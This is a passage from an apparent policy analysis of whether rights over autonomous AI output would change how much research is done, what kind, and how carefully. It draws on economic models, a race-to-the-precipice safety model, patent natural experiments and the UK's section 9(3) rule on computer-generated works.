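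Yang and Zhang's model has two periods. A regulator first decides how much an AI company must pay for each human-made work it uses in training. The payment is zero if training counts as fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The regulator also sets φ, the protection for AI output as a fraction of the protection for human work. Creators, who differ in skill, then choose to work by hand, use an AI tool or make nothing. In the second period the AI company trains a better model, and the creators choose again.

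A creator with skill x, between 0 and 1, makes a good work by hand with probability x. Her expected profit is βx − cH, where β is the share of a good work's value that copyright lets her collect and cH is her cost. With the AI tool, her chance of making a good work is λX + (1 − λ)x, where X is the tool's quality and λ is the degree to which it automates the work. Her expected profit is then φβ[λX + (1 − λ)x] − cA − p, where φ adjusts the share she collects when she uses AI, cA is her lower cost of effort, and p is the tool's price. In general, the most skilled creators work by hand, those in the middle use AI, and the least skilled make nothing. Raising φ makes using AI more profitable, so more of the skilled creators switch to it.

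These switches matter most once the company has used up the old training data and depends on new human work. Yang and Zhang prove that in that case, if training is also free, stronger protection for AI output lowers the quality of the second-period model.

The paper illustrates the effect with β and λ at 0.6, costs of 0.3 by hand and 0.05 with AI, and an initial tool quality of 0.4. The tool is free in the first period. When φ is 0.6, the most skilled creator expects to earn 0.30 by hand and 0.18 with AI. About a quarter of creators work by hand, and their work raises the tool's quality to 0.81. With full protection, the most skilled creator could earn 0.33 with AI, so even she switches. Every creator then uses the tool, nobody makes new training data, and the tool's quality stays at 0.40.

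The result is different if the AI company has to pay for training data. Stronger protection makes its service more valuable, so it buys more human work, and some creators keep working by hand because they are paid for it. In the simulations with scarce data, quality rises with protection and then falls as human work runs short. When old data are plentiful, stronger protection raises quality if the company pays for them, but makes no difference if they are free, because the company then trains as much as it can anyway.

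All this depends on human work being better training material than AI output. Yang and Zhang assume that only good human work improves the model, though they say a smaller advantage would be enough. They base the assumption on research into "model collapse", in which models get worse when they train on AI-generated data.

Newer experiments weaken it. In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers from the company PleIAs and several universities trained small language models entirely on synthetic text. Using the same amount of computation, a model with 600 million parameters scored 16–17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests than two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational documents. It did so even after the researchers gave those two models extra training in how to answer. However, the synthetic text came from 58,698 human-written Wikipedia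 articles, and the models trained on it did poorly on tests of broad web knowledge. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) also reports that purely generated textbook-style data made models worse, while the right mixture of synthetic and natural text helped.

So human work still seems necessary, but a company may need much less of it. Yang and Zhang's model can represent this as more efficient training. If each human work counts for four times as much, raising φ from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers quality only from 0.99 to 0.92, rather than from 0.81 to 0.63 as in the original illustration. Full protection would still stop progress because there would be no human work to multiply. Yang and Zhang also leave out the feedback that AI companies collect from users, which would grow as more people used the tools.

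Human work might become less useful as training data even if people kept producing it. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) describes a "curse of precision" in which people rely on a good model, their work becomes more alike, and later models learn less from it. The paper is about payment for training data, not output rights, but a right that encouraged people to use AI would presumably make the problem worse.

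Yang and Zhang's model also assumes that people can tell AI work from human work, and they point to labelling laws in China and California. If a creator can pass off AI output as her own, it already gets full protection, so changing φ has little effect. This is the nominal-human case again, with a low k. They also assume that competition leaves the AI company with no profit, so extra demand leads to a better or cheaper tool. Yang warns in London Business School's *To copyright or not to copyright* that in a less competitive market, protection for AI output could mainly benefit dominant firms and might even slow progress.

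The shortage of training data probably limits drug discovery less than it limits art. A robotic laboratory that runs a new reaction measures something nobody knew before, whether a chemist or an AI system chose the experiment. More autonomous research could therefore produce more of the data needed to train the next system.

### Which technology developers choose to build

Developers decide what kind of system to build as well as how much to spend. For example, a developer might improve an assistant for chemists or a system that works without them. According to the theory of directed technical change, research goes where it earns the most, so a policy that makes one technology more profitable attracts research to it.

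In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) apply this theory to taxes. They estimate that the effective US tax on labour is 25.5–33.5%, while the rate on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. In their model, firms automate a task whenever a machine is cheaper after tax. For the last few tasks they automate, a machine costs almost as much as a worker. The result is what they call "so-so" automation, in which the worker loses the job but output barely rises.

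If the government couldn't correct the tax rates themselves, the proposed alternative is a 10.15% tax on machines in tasks where people still have the advantage. Firms would then automate such a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than that. Employment would rise by 1.14%, and net output would fall by only 0.10%.

The human-contribution rule works somewhat like a tax on automating invention, and an output right removes that tax. In the worked example, automation must save the company more than 30 to be worthwhile under the rule, or more than 1 if the company can meet the rule by adding a nominal human at a cost of 1.

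Ordinary taxes may have an equally strong effect in the opposite direction. Suppose the human-led route's cost of 40 is all wages, and labour tax makes up 30% of that, or 12. Without the tax, the human-led route would cost 30 including harm, compared with 28 for the autonomous route. The tax would explain 12 of the autonomous route's 14-point cost advantage. This overstates the effect, because wages would probably rise if the tax disappeared, and it ignores taxes on the AI system. But where nominal humans cost little, the tax code could easily affect the chemists' jobs more than patent law does.

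The size of the tax bias is disputed. *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* argues that US law favours capital if the neutral baseline is an income tax, but disfavours it if the baseline is a consumption tax. Making robots also takes engineers, whose pay is often taxed more heavily than that of the workers the robots might replace. The same is true of an AI system that replaces a chemist.

Acemoglu and his co-authors also consider a version of the model in which the companies that develop technology receive a constant fraction, κ, of what their customers produce. If κ is 10%, a developer under a strict human-contribution rule earns 10 when a customer finds the molecule with the chemists' assistant and 7 when an autonomous system finds it. An output right raises the 7 to 10, so some research should move from tools that help chemists to systems that replace them.

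How much an output right redirects research depends on κ. Changing direction is expensive, and a developer that receives little of its customers' output has little reason to abandon the technology it already has. If users keep most of AI's value, as Peukert's figures suggest, the effect would be weak. The expense of changing direction also makes past choices persist. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that once an economy has developed too much automation technology, correcting its taxes may not be enough, and the government may also have to steer research towards other technologies. By that logic, repealing an output right after some years would not make up for the work on assistants that developers had neglected.

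The harm from excessive automation in their model is lost employment, and the model does not include accidents. To draw a conclusion about safety, one must also assume that the neglected technologies would have helped people supervise machines. That is plausible for some of them. For example, a developer whose customers employ no reviewers has little reason to build a screen that explains the system's choices to a reviewer.

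### Racing to be first

Competition to finish first can give companies another reason to remove people, because checks take time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

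A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", the difference in value to the team between winning and seeing a rival win. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is seε/μ. But each of the n teams would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut only adds danger, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or teams choose full safety if that formula gives more than 1.

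With two teams and μ = 1, both choose full safety when enmity is 0.5. Raising enmity to 1 halves their safety and increases the chance of disaster from zero to 50%. With five teams at that level of enmity, the chance would be 80%.

A larger prize reduces care only if it widens the gap between winning and losing. Doubling the value of success for the winner and losers alike would not change how much care teams take, because each would face the same trade-off at twice the scale. An exclusive right widens the gap because a company that finishes second can no longer copy the winner's molecule and must stay out of the market or pay for a licence. But the winner can already get a patent if humans led the work, or if the work was autonomous and the company can convincingly name a human as the inventor. An output right would therefore intensify the race only among companies that can't obtain valid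 patents on autonomous work today. It might also intensify the race to build inventive AI systems, if the first company to own one could patent hundreds of molecules before anyone else caught up.

In the model, disclosure can also make disaster more likely. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows how capable the other is, because a leader with a rival close behind has more reason to skimp on safety. Published patent applications would reveal some of this information, although 18 months after filing it may be too old to affect a fast race.

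In this model, one team's accident is a disaster for everybody. That assumption may fit a race to build an extremely powerful AI system, but it doesn't fit an ordinary race to develop a drug. If the winner's drug fails, a rival can still bring out its own, so a developer loses less by coming second and is less tempted to cut corners.

The result also depends on how much time a team saves by being careless. When capability matters more (μ = 2), both teams choose full safety even at the highest level of enmity. A drug company gains almost nothing on its rivals by skipping a day's safety review before years of clinical trials, but an AI developer competing to release its next system might gain weeks by skipping a month of tests.

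## Evidence from patent law: how much, what kind and how careful

Few countries have given developers a right over autonomous output, but many have strengthened, weakened or withdrawn other patent rights, and economists have studied how firms responded. The most useful studies are natural experiments, in which a reform, a court ruling or an accident of timing affects some inventions but not similar ones, so researchers can compare the two groups. The results suggest how much an output right would increase invention and which inventions it would favour. There is much less evidence on how the right would affect care, and it comes mainly from a study of competition among scientists.

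### How firms protect their inventions

In the earlier example of the drug company, an output right mattered because copying by rivals cut the molecule's value from 100 to 70. For most products, copying probably reduces the value by less. For *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Cohen, Nelson and Walsh asked the heads of American manufacturers' research laboratories how they protected the profits from their inventions. In most industries the laboratories relied mainly on secrecy and on reaching the market first, and less on patents. They also took out patents for reasons that have little to do with copying, such as blocking a rival's related patent or having something to bargain with in a dispute.

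Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, cite a survey by Levin and colleagues (1987) in which patents mattered most for drugs and medical instruments. An output right would therefore be worth most in medicine, where AI agents are already at work.

Surveys record what managers value, which may differ from what they would do under another law. Finding out what they would do requires studying firms whose rights changed.

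### How much research follows stronger patents

Japan broadened the scope of its patents in 1988. For *Do Stronger Patents Induce More Innovation?*, Sakakibara and Branstetter (1999) interviewed practitioners, who considered the change significant but thought that firms had responded only modestly. Data on 307 Japanese firms also suggested a modest response. In another version of the study, Sakakibara and Branstetter found no increase in research spending or inventive output that they could plausibly attribute to the reform.

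The reform's timing makes its effect harder to study. According to Branstetter and Nakamura, Japanese research spending grew much more slowly than American spending in the 1990s. Growth in firms' research productivity also slowed, although electronics firms largely kept to their earlier trend. The weak decade could have hidden a modest benefit from the new law, though probably not a large one. *U.S.-Japan patent systems* (Sakakibara, 2001) suggests another explanation, that firms' research is only weakly connected to the patent system because they often use patents strategically and defensively.

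Evidence from one country's reform can be misleading. In *Patent Protection and Innovation Over 150 Years*, Lerner (2002) studied 177 patent reforms in 51 countries between 1852 and 1998. Strengthening protection had less effect on innovation in countries where protection was already strong and in countries that were poor compared with others at the time. However, a country may strengthen its patents because its industries are already becoming more inventive. Lerner tried to correct for this with an instrumental variable, a factor that influences when a reform happens but has no other connection to the outcome, but he acknowledged that this only partly solved the problem.

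It isn't obvious how this pattern applies to an output right. The United States, Japan and most of Europe already have strong patents, so Lerner's results would predict a small effect. But a strict human-contribution rule leaves autonomous inventions without patent protection, and for those an output right would be closer to introducing patents than to strengthening them. The small effect is the better guess if companies can easily get around the rule by listing a nominal human inventor.

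### What patents do to later inventors

A patent can also reduce invention, because anyone who wants to build on the patented idea may need permission. Some of the best evidence comes from genetics.

Celera, a private company, began sequencing the human genome in 1999, nine years after the publicly funded Human Genome Project. It stopped after publishing a draft in 2001. The public project carried on, and by 2003 it had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft and put the data in the public domain. In the meantime, Celera used contracts to protect the genes that only it had sequenced, an arrangement closer to the European Union's database right than to a patent. It sold the data for substantial fees and required firms to negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery they made using the data.

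Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, identified 1,682 Celera genes, about 6% of all known genes. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each of them to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on about 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

Because Celera's genes might have been less promising, Williams also looked at what happened to the same gene once it entered the public domain, and compared Celera genes that became public early with those that became public late. All the methods gave similar results. Celera's protection reduced later research and product development by roughly 20–30%, even though it lasted two years at most.

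These figures leave out whatever Celera did to speed up the sequencing. When the company was founded in 1998, the public project aimed to finish by 2005. The project soon moved the date to 2003, and many observers credited competition from Celera. So Williams concludes only that paying the company a lump sum for its data might have done more good than letting it restrict access to them, not that the world would have been better off without Celera.

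The results for gene patents were different. Firms had patented the more valuable genes. Sampat and Williams (2015), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that scientists had published more about these genes even before anyone patented them. So although 13.6% of patented genes appear in diagnostic tests, compared with 6.2% of unpatented ones, the difference doesn't show that patents help later research.

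To get around this, they compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, using 1,545 applications filed between 2000 and 2005. Both groups had attracted similar amounts of research before the applications. A second comparison used differences between patent examiners. The USPTO assigns applications within a technical field to examiners more or less by chance, and some examiners grant patents more readily than others, so applications for two similar genes can have different outcomes depending on the examiner. Neither comparison showed an important effect of patents on scientific papers, clinical trials or diagnostic tests, although the second is less precise.

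Sampat and Williams think disclosure may explain the difference between Celera's contracts and the gene patents. Applicants for gene patents had to publish the whole DNA sequence, while Celera restricted access to its data. They add that Celera turned to contracts after its patent applications had failed, and that the contracts seem to have served both the company and society less well than patents would have.

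This supports the argument that refusing patents on autonomous output would lead firms to keep it secret instead of putting it in the public domain, though how strongly depends on the invention. Sampat and Williams point out that the rules for disclosing DNA sequences were unusually strict, and a patent on an AI-designed factory process might disclose much less. The study also doesn't test whether firms would have sequenced fewer genes without patents, because every gene in it had already been sequenced.

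Galasso and Schankerman looked beyond genetics, at what happens when a court strikes down a patent. Their sample consists of 1,357 rulings by the Federal Circuit between 1983 and 2008, which invalidated at least one claim of the patent in 39% of cases. A computer assigns three judges to each case at random, and the judges differ greatly. The toughest voted against patents 76% of the time and the most lenient 24%. If the three judges in a case vote to invalidate with probabilities f1, f2 and f3, the chance that at least two of them do so is

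f1f2f3 + f1f2(1 − f3) + f1(1 − f2)f3 + (1 − f1)f2f3.

If three judges each vote to invalidate patents 25% of the time, a patent before them has about a 16% chance of being invalidated. If they each do so 75% of the time, the chance is 84%. Galasso and Schankerman calculated this probability for every case from the judges' votes in other cases. The draw of judges is unrelated to the merits of the technology, so they could use the probability to separate the effect of losing a patent from the qualities that made the patent weak or strong.

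Invalidating a patent led to about 50% more citations to it from other firms' patents over the next five years. Inventors still have to cite an invalidated patent where it is relevant, so citations remain a reasonable measure of work that builds on it. The increase began only after two years, which suggests that it reflects new research and not just publicity from the ruling.

The effect varied widely around the average, and for most patents invalidation made no detectable difference. The effect appeared in computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. It also came entirely from large firms' patents, and the inventors who entered the field afterwards were mostly small firms.

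Bargaining can explain this. Suppose a small firm has an idea for a product that builds on a large firm's patent and would earn either 10 or 50 after costs. Only the small firm knows which. The large firm can ask for a licence fee of 10, which the small firm will always accept, or 50, which it will accept only if the product would earn 50. If the chance of that is above 20%, the large firm earns more on average by asking for 50, and the small firm then doesn't make the product if it would earn only 10. Galasso and Schankerman's model also includes a case in which patents help. If two firms could each develop the product but only one would profit, both may hold back, and a patent owner can prevent this by licensing only one of them.

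Only about one in 2,000 patents granted between 1980 and 1999 was valuable enough to reach the Federal Circuit, so the 50% figure probably overstates the effect for an ordinary patent. A more basic limit is that the owners in this study had already made their inventions, and striking down a patent afterwards is different from telling inventors in advance that they can't have one. Galasso and Schankerman make this point themselves.

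The 2014 ruling in *Alice v. CLS Bank* came closer to such an announcement. The US Supreme Court rejected patent claims on software, which put many existing software patents in doubt and made new ones harder to get. *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition* (Acikalin, Caskurlu, Hoberg and Phillips, 2022) uses machine learning to estimate how exposed each firm's patents were to the ruling. Exposed firms filed fewer patents afterwards. Large exposed firms gained sales and faced fewer lawsuits, while small ones faced more competition and earned less. Yet the small firms spent more on research and had more of their employees sign non-disclosure agreements.

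Software firms thus kept doing research after losing much of their patent protection, though some turned to secrecy, as Celera had. A developer of AI agents that write software would probably respond similarly without an output right. A drug company might not, because it can't sell a pill and keep the molecule secret.

### Which inventions firms choose

Patents may affect what people invent more than how much. Petra Moser studied this using catalogues from the 1851 London and 1876 Philadelphia world's fairs. The exhibits included unpatented inventions, so she could compare countries that had patent laws with countries that didn't. In *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (2005), she found that inventors in countries without patent laws concentrated on a few industries, such as scientific instruments, where they had other ways to protect against imitation. Inventors in countries with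 patent laws worked in a wider range of industries.

Only a handful of countries lacked patent laws, and they may have specialised for other reasons. Switzerland, for instance, would probably have made good watches under any law. But the pattern is what we would expect if patents matter mainly for things that are easy to copy, which fits the survey answers. Sampat and Williams report that Moser later extended the data to 1915 and found that prize-winning exhibits were more likely to have patents. They found a similar result for genes, with firms seeking protection for the most valuable ones.

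The length of protection also affects which drugs companies have reason to develop. A drug company usually applies for its patent before it begins clinical trials, so the trials use up part of the 20-year term. Trials that take 4 years leave up to 16 years of exclusive sales, while trials that take 14 years leave up to 6. Trials that measure survival are short for patients with advanced cancer, longer for patients whose cancer was caught early, and longest for drugs meant to prevent the disease. The patent system therefore favours drugs for patients with advanced cancer.

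In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) looked for this bias and found that companies put less money into cancer research that needs long trials. They also compared privately and publicly funded trials, since public funders have less reason to worry about patents running out. They couldn't fully separate the effect of the patent term from the effect of impatience, because investors who dislike waiting would prefer short trials even if patents lasted for ever.

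A 1976 change in Japanese law is in one respect a closer match for an output right, because it made a new category of invention patentable. Until then, drug companies in Japan could not patent a medicine itself. Aoki and Saiki (2005), in *Implications of Product Patents*, report that after the change the domestic market became more concentrated and the quality of companies' drug innovation changed. They compared the years before and after 1976, so other changes in the industry may explain part of the difference.

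These studies make it likely that an output right would steer AI systems towards things that competitors can easily copy, such as molecules and materials, and away from things their owners can keep secret. The right's effect would also depend on its term. A sui generis right that lasted five years from the application would expire before many clinical trials had ended, so it would do little for new drugs unless the term began when the drug went on sale. The same five-year right would be worth more to a company whose AI system designed consumer products.

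The safety worry concerns a different shift, from human-led to autonomous research. If inventors move towards the industries where the law rewards them, they may also move towards the methods it rewards. That is a reasonable extrapolation, but Moser, like Budish and his colleagues, observed choices between products, not between employing chemists and running a machine.

### Haste and quality

Almost all research on patents counts inventions, spending or citations. How carefully inventors work under a given rule is much harder to measure. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured this in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

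These scientists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores every structure for quality. One score measures how fine the detail in the experimental data is, much like the resolution of a photograph. Another measures how well the model fits data that the scientists set aside for checking, and a third counts the parts of the model that are bent at implausible angles. None of these scores depends on how interesting the protein is. The archive also records the dates when a team collected its data and submitted the finished structure.

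Hill and Stein studied the first published structures of 20,434 proteins. They estimated how much scientific credit each protein offered by predicting its citations from facts scientists knew beforehand, such as which organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

Among university and company scientists, the promising proteins were about 60% more likely to attract rival teams working at the same time. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Adjusting for the proteins' size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only about 10%, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise mainly because promising proteins are harder to solve. Much of the gap also remained when Hill and Stein compared projects by the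 same lead scientist, so it can't be mostly due to careless scientists choosing fashionable proteins.

The most convincing comparison is with structural-genomics consortia, whose scientists have less interest in winning credit. These large, mostly public projects aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. Both groups did work of similar quality on unpromising proteins, but as the proteins became more promising, quality fell much faster among the scientists competing for credit. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, 0.4 standard deviations and more than four months of work, to competition.

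The consortia also show that speed alone doesn't lower quality. They usually finished a structure a year sooner than other scientists, largely because they didn't wait to write a paper. Quality fell when scientists cut short their work on a valuable protein for fear that somebody else would finish first.

Hill and Stein then ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told some of them, at random, that a rival was almost certainly working on it. These scientists expected to finish in 11 months, while those who thought they had no rivals expected to take 17. The scientists told of a rival also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index that covered steps such as repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis. That drop is small compared with the one-third cut in time, but it may be an underestimate, since few scientists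 like to admit that they would skip a check. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers in several fields gave similar results, although fewer than one in ten of the people contacted replied.

The lower quality mattered in practice because drug designers need accurate structures, and 35–45% of the structures from competing scientists missed the usual thresholds, depending on the measure. Later teams closed about three quarters of the quality gap, but they generally had to start from scratch, and the best version of a structure appeared on average four years after the first. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The upper figure is probably too high because it treats every repeated structure as a repair.

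### How far the parallel with safety goes

In the literature on rewards for discovery, Hill and Stein's study comes closest to measuring a safety effect. It used an objective measure of care and compared people who competed for a reward with people who mostly didn't. The result also agrees with the race model, in which teams take fewer precautions when losing is worse for them. A review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend new research, connected the study to patents, which go to the first applicant and may encourage inventors to file quickly instead of refining their work.

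The pressure could be greater in a patent race, because a company beaten to a patent may be shut out of the market altogether, while scientists who come second still get something. A separate study by Hill and Stein (2023), *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish it.

On the other hand, a patent can end a race early. Structural biologists once had an informal custom that did the same. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, the uncertain part of the job, other teams usually left it to finish the structure. The custom faded as the field became crowded, but in Hill and Stein's model such a rule would lead teams to take the right amount of time. A drug company that patents a molecule before its trials is in a similar position, although the patent's fixed term still gives it a reason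 to hurry. An output right might therefore make companies rush the discovery of a molecule and take more care in developing it. If AI agents do the discovering, companies would be rushing the stage that the fewest people are watching.

An accident can also do permanent harm, such as when a toxic gas kills a laboratory worker, whereas a poor protein structure wastes other scientists' time but can be replaced later. Companies may guard against such accidents even when they rush other work, because accidents are expensive and regulators punish companies for them. But they don't always succeed. Hill and Stein mention the trial of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, in which the company mistakenly gave some volunteers half doses, probably because of extreme time pressure.

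The largest gap in the parallel is that competition didn't push scientists out of these projects. Teams working on the most promising proteins were slightly larger than the others, with about 7.5 authors per paper compared with 6.5, and their work was still worse. So a reward can reduce care without reducing the number of people involved, and keeping people on a project doesn't guarantee care if they are all in a hurry. This partly supports the claim about output rights, because a legal reward could make research less safe even if every chemist kept her job. It also partly weakens the claim, because a rule requiring a human inventor may not protect anyone from the effects of a race.

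### What to expect from an output right

There is little reason to be confident that an output right would greatly increase total invention. Japan's broader patents had no clear effect, and software firms kept investing after losing much of their protection. In computing and electronics, new rights could even hold back small firms that build on other companies' work. An increase is most plausible in drug development, where copying is easy and trials are expensive, but none of these studies measured how much drug research would disappear without patents. The scale effect described earlier, in which income from the right pays for autonomous projects that nobody would otherwise start, is therefore uncertain and probably modest outside medicine.

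An effect on the direction of invention is more likely. The evidence from the surveys, the world's fairs and the cancer trials covers different periods and methods, but all of it indicates that inventors favour work whose profits they can protect for long enough. We can predict with fair confidence that an output right would draw autonomous research towards inventions that are easy to copy. Whether it would also draw companies away from human-led research is much less certain.

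Human involvement did not vary in any of these studies. People did the inventing before and after every reform and ruling, and the law treated their methods alike. The studies can therefore show how firms respond to exclusive rights in general, but not how many chemists a company would keep if it no longer needed one to get a patent, or whether its laboratory would be more dangerous without them.

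## Countries that already protect works without a human author

Unlike those patent reforms, laws in a few countries already reward output that nobody wrote or conceived. The oldest, in the United Kingdom, dates from 1988. These laws are the closest thing to a direct test of whether an output right draws money into autonomous systems. If it does, some sign of that investment should have appeared in those countries.

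### The UK rule on computer-generated works

The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works "generated by a computer in circumstances such that there is no human author". Section 9(3) treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author, and the copyright lasts 50 years from the work's creation. For works made with a general-purpose AI system, the author will usually be the person who typed the prompt, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

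Fifty years of protection is worth nearly as much as the longer term a human author gets. An artist who paints a picture at 30 and dies at 80 has 120 years of protection, because her copyright lasts for her life plus 70 years. If the picture earns the same amount every year and its owner discounts future income at 7% a year, protection for T years is worth 1 − 1.07^−T as much as permanent protection. That is 97% for 50 years and almost 100% for 120. On paper, then, the UK has rewarded machine-made pictures nearly as well as human ones. It has not done so for inventions, because its patent law still requires a human inventor.

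Ministers had AI in mind when they wrote the rule. Lord Young of Graffham, the minister responsible, told Parliament that no earlier copyright law anywhere had tried to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. The government wanted people to be able to invest in future AI systems "with confidence". It also wanted to cover weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. These were valuable, but in 1988 it was unclear whether copyright protected them.

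The rule applies only to original works, and this limit has become a bigger problem over time. British courts now call a work original if it is the author's own intellectual creation and reflects her personality and creative choices, a test the Court of Appeal applied in *THJ Systems v. Sheridan* (2023). A work with no human author can hardly reflect an author's personality, so some lawyers doubt that section 9(3) can ever apply. The UK government thinks a court would probably find a way to apply it, because Parliament plainly meant it to have an effect, but admits that nobody knows how a court would define an original work made entirely by a machine.

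Judges have rarely had to decide who owns a computer-generated work. Lawyers usually cite *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), which concerned the images that a computer pool game displayed during play. The judge held that if the images were computer-generated, the man who designed and programmed the game had made the arrangements for them, not the player. By analogy, the owner of an AI picture might be the developer rather than the user, contrary to what the government now expects. A company deciding in 2015 whether to build a picture generator would have known from the statute that somebody would own the pictures, but not who the owner would be.

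UK copyright in sound recordings, films and broadcasts goes to the producer or broadcaster as a reward for investment, and nobody needs to have been creative. A recording of birdsong qualifies, and so does a recording that an AI system generates. The copyright covers the recording but not the tune, so a rival could still perform the same tune. Even with that limit, the UK already protects AI-generated music and video without relying on section 9(3). The European Union requires its members to protect recordings and films in a similar way.

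### What the government's review found

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the UK government consulted the public on copyright and AI, including whether to keep section 9(3). It said at the outset that it would prefer to repeal the provision unless respondents supplied good evidence of its benefits. In March 2026, it reported "minimal evidence" that anyone actively used the protection or that it had a material effect on creativity and innovation, and proposed removing the protection.

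The consultation drew 11,520 responses, most of them from copyright owners and the creative industries, and many based on campaigners' template letters. Fewer than half answered the questions about computer-generated works. Of those who answered them through the online survey, 78% opposed keeping the protection, often because machine-made works compete with human ones. The responses show what artists and publishers want, but they are poor evidence about whether the protection affects investment, because few of the respondents build or finance AI systems.

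Some respondents did expect removing the protection to harm their own organisation, but their written answers give little reason to read this as lost income. Only 34% answered the government's question about the effect on their organisation, and 41% of those, or about 14% of all respondents, expected a negative one. The most common theme in the written answers was that removal would cause confusion and that reform might be better. Some respondents may also have feared for works they make with AI's help, which would remain protected. The government suspected this of one company, which warned of losses if AI content came to supply 20–30% of output in games or publishing.

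AI companies had the most obvious interest in defending the right, but few discussed it in detail. OpenAI told the government that removal would not affect it because it does "not claim copyright over generated outputs". OpenAI could still gain from the right indirectly. On the government's reading, section 9(3) would usually give the copyright to OpenAI's customers, who might pay more for output they could own, just as the developer in the earlier example could charge the drug company more once autonomous molecules became patentable. But a company that expected to earn much from this would presumably have objected to repeal. A very small number of respondents did warn that repeal might make AI systems less appealing to users.

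The finding of minimal use has its own weakness, because UK copyright needs no registration and a company can rely on section 9(3) without leaving any record. A games studio that sells machine-made scenery under licence may never have asked which provision protects it. The lack of court cases could mean that the right is worthless, or that nobody has yet found it worthwhile to contest. Some respondents said they didn't use the protection or saw no substantial value in it, which is better evidence than the lack of court cases.

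The UK government also argues that the original reason for the right no longer applies. Machine-made works were difficult and expensive to produce in the 1980s, but an AI system can now produce them in bulk at very low cost. Other laws have since covered some of the material that ministers worried about, such as compilations of weather data. The U.S. Copyright Office doubted the need for new incentives on similar grounds. *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* (2025) also recommends repeal, based on the history of how lobbyists and officials shaped the provision.

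Some respondents preferred to shorten the right, typically to between 2 and 10 years, to match the small effort involved. At the same discount rate as before, such terms would be worth roughly 13% to 49% of permanent protection. That would cut the reward for autonomous output far more than the present 50-year limit does.

In its review, the government judged its options by whether they made the law clear, rewarded creative output without over-regulating, and encouraged human creativity without holding back technology. It did not consider safety, including how many people AI users employ to check the output and whether ownership affects that number.

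### Repeal has not yet followed

The March report did not itself change the law, as Wilkins (2026) points out in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*. In July, a final decision on section 9(3) was still pending, according to *GenAI & IP*, a briefing by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. In October, the chair of the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee complained that the government had not yet said what regulatory action it would take on AI and copyright, and asked which minister was now responsible (*AI and copyright*, 2026).

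UK law also protects a product's design, meaning its appearance, when the design has no human author, and gives the right to the person who arranged its creation. In 2025 the government proposed removing this protection too (Pinsent Masons, *UK reconsiders computer-generated designs protections*). It published its response to the wider design consultation on 4 November 2026, and will make the changes that require legislation "when parliamentary time allows" (Young, 2026, *Registered design disputes to get small claims court route for first time*).

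Repealing section 9(3) would make it matter more whether a person or a machine wrote a work. At present, a British company gains little by pretending that a person wrote its AI system's output, since it can expect 50 years of protection anyway. After repeal, only text with a human author would have copyright, so the company would have a reason to name a nominal author. The government says AI-assisted works will keep their protection, but lawyers at Proskauer object that hardly anyone doubted this. In their view, the real dispute is about agents that work without meaningful human direction and software produced mainly by prompting, and the government's report does not resolve it.

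Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, give an example that would be hard to place on either side of that boundary. A user asks an agent for a report on climate policy, expecting an analysis of what it costs to cut emissions. After reading recent research, the agent instead focuses the report on the ethics of adapting to a warmer world.

### Similar laws elsewhere

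The UK government lists India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore among the places with protection similar to section 9(3), and adds that courts there, like those in the UK, have hardly tested it. Some summaries of the March report wrongly describe the provision as exclusively British. RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* calls it a "unique UK right", and Mondaq's *UK government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* claims that no other jurisdiction has such a provision.

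These countries add less evidence than their number suggests, because they have related legal traditions and a developer in any of them faces much the same doubt about what the protection is worth. In August 2026, Singapore began asking the public who should count as the creator of AI-assisted work, among other questions (Zaidi 2026, *Singapore moves to strengthen IP framework amid rise of AI*). India is a much larger market than the others, but a right that nobody has enforced may be worth little even there.

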